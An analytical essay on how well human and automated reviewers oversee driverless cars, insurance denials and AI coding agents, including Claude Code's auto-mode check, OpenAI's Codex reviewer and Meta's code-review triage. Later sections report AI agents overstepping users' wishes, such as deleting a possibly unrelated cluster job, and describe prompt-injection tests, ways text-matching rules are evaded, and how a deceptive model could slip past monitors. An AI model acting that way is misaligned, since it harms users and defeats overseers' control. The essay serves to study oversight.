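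The payment company could copy this with a simple rule. Its reviewer has 25 minutes to get to an alert and review it, and she can finish about 16 in that time. Once 16 alerts are waiting, she will probably get to the next one too late. From then on, the software could hold flagged payments until she approves them, turning live supervision into a gate until the queue is shorter. Some payments would reach suppliers late, but if one faulty import set off 200 alerts, about 180 payments would no longer go unchecked past the deadline.

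### What the companies disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote assistants. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, all seven refused to say how often the assistants help, which anyone would need to know to judge the staffing.

Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of how well its cars perform, since the cars resolve most requests unaided. That is a fair point about the cars, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether 70 assistants are enough. Waymo could address its objection by publishing only the number of requests that a person handled. The company says that requests per mile have fallen materially as the software improved, so staffing need not grow in proportion to the fleet, but it has not published the figures behind this.

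The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The figures below are one-way times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
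| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | Not reported |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office finds the spread worrying and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance, where the car keeps driving itself. For such advice, a difference of a tenth of a second probably matters much less than the time a request spends waiting for a person.

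Markey had asked how long that wait lasts, on average and in the worst case, from the car's request until a human begins to deal with it. Waymo's latency figure leaves out the time it takes to assign a request, review it and respond. The company added that the total averages "a matter of seconds", but it gave no worst case, and the average doesn't reflect the waits of cars that stood in San Francisco's junctions for minutes.

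Several companies say that slow or missing answers are not a danger, because the vehicle will stop safely on its own. If a Waymo car loses contact with the assistants, it can drive on to find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar fallbacks.

A stop that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for the street. The industry calls this fallback a "minimal risk condition". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new rules for testing driverless vehicles, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle of a junction with an ambulance behind it might meet that definition. Smith has been pushing for four years for the technical standard to set a minimum for what counts. Anyone relying on a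 vehicle to stop if nobody answers should ask where it will stop, and what happens if a few hundred others stop too.

The California rules address some of what went wrong in the blackout. From July 2026, a company applying to test driverless cars has to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. It must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request. It also has to describe its response times for remote assistance, including average and maximum latency. The 30-second limit is in effect a staffing rule, but the number of people needed to meet it depends on whether the company plans for an ordinary day or a blackout.

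Federal rules have been slower to arrive. Markey has asked the national road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Waymo keeps expanding. By August it was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they continued to meet situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

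### The school bus in Austin

A team with enough staff to answer promptly can still give the wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

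This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles, all human-driven, also passed the bus. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause. It has since expanded its investigation to include another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

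Markey's office takes the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and it is hard to disagree. The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. Lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, since the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines. A delay of 150 milliseconds would not explain the bad advice either, because the bus was standing still.

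The car had plenty of time, because it had already stopped and could have waited until the bus drove off. An assistant was available and answered while the children were still boarding. The car would have done better without a reply, even though the arrangement worked by every measure of time and workload.

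## Checking what reviewers catch

One wrong answer about a school bus doesn't show how often remote assistants get such questions wrong. To find out, somebody has to know the right answers and count the errors. The number to look for is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop out of those they are shown. It is harder to get than response times or staffing figures, because a wrongly approved action looks like any other approval until someone discovers the damage.

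### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt and waits for the user's approval before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many subscribers instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the change.

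Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the rest of the table.

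| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table bears on a common proposal, which is to keep a person behind the software as a backstop. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught six. Adding them to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. (People who saw only the leftovers might have read them more carefully, so this is a rough guide.)

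These gates met both the time condition and the workload condition, and they still let through six dangerous commands in seven.

The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may be due to a different mix of testers at the later prompts. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the late group unless the vendor timed the commands at random.

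These numbers also call for caution because the testers were not working on their own code, and people have little reason to guard an environment they know is disposable. They might read more closely if their employer's database were at stake. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them tend to take more care, so it is hard to say which way the setting pushed the result. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a check built to block destructive actions should do well on those. It might do worse on an action that is wrong only because of something the user knows.

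A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The best clue about false alarms comes from Gusto, a customer, where about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes the new mode as a way to leave the agent running for hours, which gives it a reason to publish tests in which the check performs best.

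None of this comes close to explaining the difference between 800 commands and six. The 13.6% catch rate is a much weaker guide to other jobs. It shows that the rate can be very low even when the reviewers are professionals and the danger is plain on the screen, so a company that hasn't measured its own reviewers' catch rate shouldn't assume it is high.

### What users do with the prompts

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that, because careful reviewers also approve most requests when few are wrong. For example, only one in a thousand of the payment agent's payments is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

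Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so people evidently do push back when the agent asks them about the whole job. Comparing this figure with the rejection rate for single commands exaggerates the difference in attention, though, because most single commands are routine, while users may reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted.

Many users have stopped relying on permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

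Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones.

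This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more harm even if the reviewing is excellent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag the two modes for different reasons. A model did the grading, and it could miss the same things as the automated check. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested and is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion by itself.

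Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, despite the 13.6% catch rate. This makes more sense if reviewers do it rarely and set aside time for it, rather than answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

### Why people miss things they are looking at

Psychologists were already studying this problem in 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock-like dial and report when its hand occasionally jumped two steps instead of one.

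*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be more attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to be careful may not help.

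In some of the later experiments, people also reacted more slowly as the watch went on. A tired live supervisor may therefore miss more problems and take longer to respond to those she notices, so a response time measured in the first ten minutes of a shift will make the arrangement look faster than it is.

Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one they are unsure of, or stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause. Making it easy to raise a doubtful case could help a reluctant reviewer, but it won't help one who has stopped looking.

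Mackworth's task resembles live supervision more than a gate, where reviewers must give an answer on every case. Research by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues fits the gate better. They had people search images of luggage for forbidden objects. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a forbidden object from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

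Experimenters have repeated this many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that climb from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher, when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. The leading explanation is that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before reporting one, and may also stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changes. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to beginners.

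Feedback has a different effect here than in Mackworth's experiments. Several studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found that telling searchers after every item whether they were right made the problem worse, because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback that stressed their misses reduced the problem. A company giving its reviewers feedback would do better to tell them what they wrongly approved than to confirm their correct approvals.

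A reviewer at the payment agent's gate who spends 90 seconds on each payment will encounter a wrong one about once in 25 hours of reviewing. The closest comparison is a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

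The obvious remedies have done badly. In one series of experiments, Wolfe's group tried making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, among other things. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one approach improved detection of rare targets: short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. It also produced more false alarms. (Planting known errors among real cases is a related idea, and an auditor can use it to measure the catch rate.)

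Rarity does not always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which it did not, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. If so, reviewers might notice a payment of €2,000,000 in place of €2,000 however rare such errors were, but the right amount sent to a plausible-looking wrong account would not stand out.

### Leaning on the machine

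A reviewer of an AI system faces another difficulty that Mackworth's watchers did not, because the system has already given an answer and is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer even when it is wrong. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Their error rates were around 55% in scenarios where they had the information needed to catch the mistake.

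People seem to agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view, as Mitchell and colleagues note. They suggest having reviewers sometimes record their own judgement first. For a payment, this could mean looking up the supplier's account number before seeing the one the agent filled in. That would take longer than 90 seconds, so the staffing calculation would change too.

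Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when they must step in. She was making an argument about automated systems in general, not reporting an experiment, but it could plausibly apply to an accounts clerk who has approved the agent's payments for three years and no longer remembers what a forged invoice looks like.

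Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings to argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". The user supervises the agent while trying to get her own work done, and its repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue. She starts taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because she is no longer doing the work herself, she knows it less well, and her next review is worse.

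They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including whether users approve what the agent did. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce more of it and are harder to review critically, even if no developer intends this.

The claim covers both loss of attention within a single session and loss of skill over years, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Loss of attention is well documented, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the argument. The evidence for loss of skill comes more from user reports and research in other fields. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but it did not measure whether they had become worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues present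 the feedback loop as a possibility.

Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and relies on a person to authorise them, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether people will adapt, and the settings files suggest that many users already have, by switching the prompts off.

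### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers of decisions about people can work just as fast. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. "We literally click and submit," one of the doctors said, and former employees said company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file.

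At that speed, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At one minute each, those would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx is simple sorting software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or AI, and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. According to Cigna, the check takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also maintains that its medical directors do review the claims where the codes don't match.

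Cigna's statement is partly fair. If an insurer denies a claim only because two codes disagree, a doctor may have little to add, and a clerk or a computer could send the letter. But many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, and it hardly matters for that requirement whether the software counts as AI. Cigna gives no figure of its own in the statement for how long its doctors spent.

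Patients sued, and the company argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the system. The health plan promised a decision by a medical director, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the company's reading of that promise. In the court's view, the algorithm is still the decision-maker even if a director "pushes the button". The court added that, at 1.2 seconds a case, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

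The court was ruling on allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage, and it dismissed part of the suit. It also found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a trial was scheduled for November 2027.

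A review time of 1.2 seconds limits what the reviewer could have caught, since a doctor who hasn't opened the file can find only the mistakes visible on the list. It doesn't give a catch rate, because it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

### Reviewers who overrule the wrong things

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that it isn't enough for reviewers to disagree with the machine more often. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

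The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Deciders earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. One group decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate.

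The warning made no difference to how much people relied on the system. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet these reviewers often overruled both systems, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even so, the discriminatory system did shift their choices.

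The set-up was not a pure test of oversight, because participants were paid for picking good performers, not for spotting discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either system than they did from their own choices, though only a few euros were at stake. But real reviewers have mixed incentives too. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

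A company therefore can't infer the catch rate from the approval rate. Claude Code's users approve nearly everything, while the participants in this experiment overruled nearly half of the recommendations, and in both cases the reviewing did little to stop the harm. The company needs to know whether reviewers object to the bad cases specifically.

### A review that worked

Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's investigation, eventually got a proper review. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. He then requested an external review. An outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

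This is a single case, but comparing the two appeals is useful. Both doctors dealt with one patient rather than a batch, and the second Cigna doctor evidently knew what was in the records. The doctor who corrected the mistake was independent of the company that had made it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who oversees an AI agent's output should not be someone who benefits from its approval.

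Such reviews are slow and rare. Van Terheyden's came seven months after the test, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The other measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the AI system, also take up working time. Good laboratory evidence supports breaks. It is unclear whether all the measures together would raise a catch rate of 13.6% to an acceptable level, and users may dislike them, since there are early signs that people prefer systems that let them rely on the AI.

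### Twelve wrong payments

The calculations for the payment agent have so far assumed that an overseer who reaches a wrong payment in time will recognise it. Suppose instead that the 38 reviewers at the gate do no better than Anthropic's testers. The figures are only an illustration, because accounts staff with 90 seconds and an invoice in front of them might do far better than programmers clicking through prompts, or worse.

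| Catch rate | Wrong payments stopped each day | Daily loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | €0 |
| 13.6% | 1.6 | €20,700 |
| 5% | 0.6 | €22,800 |

Reviewing all 12,000 payments costs €12,000 a day. At a catch rate of 13.6% it saves about €3,300, and at 5% it saves €1,200. The reviewers would have to catch half of the wrong payments to cover the cost of the gate, so on these figures the company would lose less money without it.

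The live supervisor with 36 alerts an hour is in a better position. If all 12 wrong payments are among the day's 360 alerts, one case in 30 is wrong instead of one in 1,000. The research on rare targets suggests that the same person would miss fewer wrong payments at that higher rate.

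## Choosing which actions wait for a human

Most of the live supervisor's advantage comes from the software that picked out her 360 alerts. A gate can likewise hold back only some payments, but then somebody has to decide which actions wait for a person.

### When a gate pays

A gate on an action is worth its cost if

*probability of harm × catch rate × loss prevented > cost of review + cost of delay*

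A review costs €1, and a perfect reviewer would save an average of €2 per payment. If delay costs nothing, holding every payment for review therefore saves money only when the reviewer's catch rate is above 50%.

Now suppose that software scores each payment's risk, and that the riskiest 5% contain 60% of the errors. Those 600 payments a day include 7.2 wrong ones on average, or one in 83. A perfect reviewer would save an average of €24 per payment reviewed, so the gate saves more than it costs if reviewers catch more than about 4% of the errors. Reviewing 60 payments an hour would keep one and a half people constantly busy, so the company needs two reviewers at their desks instead of 38.

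The last column of the table uses a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed.

| Payments gated each day | Wrong ones among them | Cost of review | Break-even catch rate | Daily result at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 12 | €12,000 | 50% | Loses €8,740 |
| The riskiest 600 | 7.2 | €600 | 4.2% | Gains €1,360 |
| A random 600 | 0.6 | €600 | 50% | Loses €440 |
| The other 11,400 | 4.8 | €11,400 | None | Loses €10,090 |

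Reviewing the 11,400 payments in the bottom row would lose money even if the reviewer caught every error, because each review costs €1 and the expected loss per payment is €0.84. But without review, the 4.8 wrong payments among them still cost the company €9,600 a day.

Delay usually costs money. If holding a payment costs €5 in late fees and annoyed suppliers, the break-even rate for the riskiest group rises from 4% to 25%, and requiring approval for every payment can't break even. Reviewers add to this cost when they wrongly stop good payments.

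### What to look for in an action

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. At a 13.6% catch rate, a €2,000 payment is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 in 272 chance of being wrong. For a €200,000 payment, the threshold is 1 in 27,200. The company should therefore rank payments by expected loss rather than by risk of error alone.

The loss prevented should also exclude any loss that someone would have undone without the gate. If a live supervisor would recall 80% of the wrong payments anyway, gating a risky payment prevents an average loss of €400 instead of €2,000, and the break-even catch rate rises to 21%.

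Messages to other people are hard to undo, and some keen users of coding agents don't let the agents send them unchecked. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who lets Claude Code run unattended for all his own coding. When it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the software not to approve emails or chat messages. Because Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, the exceptions they make are more informative than their praise.

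An unusual action, such as a first payment to a new account, is more likely to be wrong. Its risk is also harder to estimate reliably, because the company has few similar cases to learn from. It is sensible to send such an action to a person by default, provided the person can judge it.

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what she is shown. If a wrong account number looks plausible and she has only the invoice, she will catch almost none of these errors, and requiring her approval is useless against them, however large the payment. Suppose that spending five more minutes per payment to call the supplier would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%. The riskiest 600 payments would then need nine reviewers instead of two. Even after paying all nine for the whole day, the company would be about €3,600 better off, compared with about €1,160 with two reviewers doing quick checks. Calling suppliers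 about all 12,000 payments would be far too expensive.

The rule is less useful when nobody can estimate the probability of a mistake, such as a rare one that could bankrupt the company. It also leaves out values that have no price. In both cases, banning the action or always requiring human approval may be better than a calculation based on invented numbers.

### Plans, steps and samples

A person who approves an agent's plan makes one decision instead of dozens, and Claude Code's users do object to plans. The payment agent's plan might list the day's suppliers and totals. A reviewer could spot a supplier she has never heard of, or a total ten times the usual one, but not a wrong digit in an account number.

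Agents also depart from reasonable plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

Step-by-step approval would have shown the user the deletion before it happened. But it depends on someone still reading the prompts after the fiftieth, and it can miss harm spread over several steps. For example, twelve payments of €900 to one new account may each look ordinary.

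A random sample makes a poor gate, as the table shows, but it is useful for finding what the risk score misses. Among the 11,400 payments that nobody reviews, one in 2,375 is wrong. If the company checked 100 of these each day, after they had gone out, it would find a wrong one about every 24 days. That is too slow to measure the error rate precisely, but if a new fault made one payment in 50 wrong, the sample would contain about two on the first day. The checker would also have no 30-minute deadline, so she would have time to ring suppliers.

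These methods work better together. A person can approve the plan, software can compare each step with it and send her the risky exceptions, and someone else can review a sample of the rest.

### Meta's risk scores

Meta sorts code changes by risk on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

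Meta's model scores how likely each change is to cause a serious failure. For example, it can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. This ratio is less favorable than the invented one in the payment company example. If the riskiest 10% of payments contained 60% of the errors, the break-even catch rate would double to 8.3% and the gate would need four reviewers.

A change needs more than a low score to skip human review. Some code always goes to a person, including code that falls under financial reporting law. A language model then reads the remaining changes, and any that show a sign of risk go to a human reviewer. For code written by people, only the safest 5% of changes qualify by default. For recurring tasks that Meta has given to an AI agent, the limit can rise to 50%, but only if the task has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected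 or reversed its changes. Most tasks also have a daily cap.

Meta also uses later review and live supervision. Some changes written by people go live immediately, and a person reviews them afterwards. Approved changes from bots wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

The system has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it put into use cause incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and staff reverse them a third as often. These figures overstate the benefit of the system's review, because it selects changes that look safe, and those would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would take changes with the same risk score and have people review half of them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not causal.

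### Claude Code's first-pass check

A first-pass check is software that lets an action proceed, blocks it or sends it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, first sorts actions by the damage they could do. It lets the agent read and search files, because this can't change anything, and edit files inside the user's project, because the user can restore the old version. It sends most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, to a separate model.

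That model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons at length before making a final decision. By default it blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, switching off security logs, searching for passwords the user didn't supply, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems.

The check lifts some blocks if the user has asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

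After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to approve actions, the run ends instead.

A company can also require human approval for particular commands, but these rules match the command's text. A rule for commands that begin with "git push" won't catch the same command with an extra option between the two words. Anyone testing such a rule should try several ways of writing the command.

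Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks changes to live infrastructure himself, as Anthropic advises. His reasoning is close to the cost rule. He told Vorwerck he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

The check also misses some harmful actions. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The quick first look alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

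Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tried to get past the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, but the check also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, and the 17% miss rate from real sessions supports that warning. An agent that is trying to help can be harder to catch than an obvious attack.

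### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check but works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands. A second AI agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

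The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 83% on real cases because the two companies used different tests.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then override one refusal, which allows a single retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. OpenAI also advises users who get too many reviews to change the sandbox's boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. But a wider boundary lets more actions run without review.

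Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, compared the two products for Anthropic in July 2026. It hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer switched on.

Most of the apparent advantage of Anthropic's check came from the difference between the models. With no check, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's check, auto mode, therefore had almost nothing to stop, while OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterward.

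### Who sets the threshold

Once software sorts the cases, the most important decision is where to set the threshold for human review, and the reviewers usually have no part in it. The payment company's two reviewers could make no mistakes, and the company would still lose €9,600 a day to payments they never saw.

Suppose Anthropic's check performed equally well on payments, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. The quick look alone would send her 1,020 good payments a day and miss 0.8 of the 12 wrong ones. Adding the second look would cut the good payments to 48, but the check would miss two wrong ones. The stricter setting, the quick look alone, costs about €970 more in reviews and puts an extra €2,500 of bad payments in front of her. It is worthwhile if she catches more than about 39% of them, so setting the threshold properly requires knowing the reviewers' catch rate.

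Developers have reasons to prefer fewer alarms. OpenAI accepted a code reviewer that missed somewhat more problems, reasoning that people bypass one that raises too many alarms. This argument is reasonable, and the habits of Claude Code's users support it. It also means a product's default setting reflects what its users will tolerate, which may not suit a company that pays people to review.

Meta relaxed one of its limits so that the safest 50% of changes, up from 25%, could qualify to skip human review. Each part of the company can choose its own limits, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for changes made by bots. In Claude Code, a developer's personal exception can override some of an employer's blocks, but not those the employer has made absolute. Anyone judging such an arrangement should ask who can change its rules and who finds out when the rules change.

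### When the checker makes the same mistake

Two checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions would probably miss more than 3% together, the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If a person and a model tend to miss the same commands, two similar models may overlap even more.

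Both companies use an AI model to check another AI model, often one of their own. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a post about the launch by the programmer Willison, quotes documentation saying that the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if a different model was doing the work. Using a different model helps if it makes different mistakes. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger and then, as agents that overstep often do, wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

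Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the check, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page reach it. But the check then can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. This gives it more information, some of which could mislead it. Anthropic's check did worse on the overstepping cases when it saw the extra material, but one company's test on a small set of cases doesn't show which design is better.

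Neither design would reliably stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. Drawing on its pre-deployment tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

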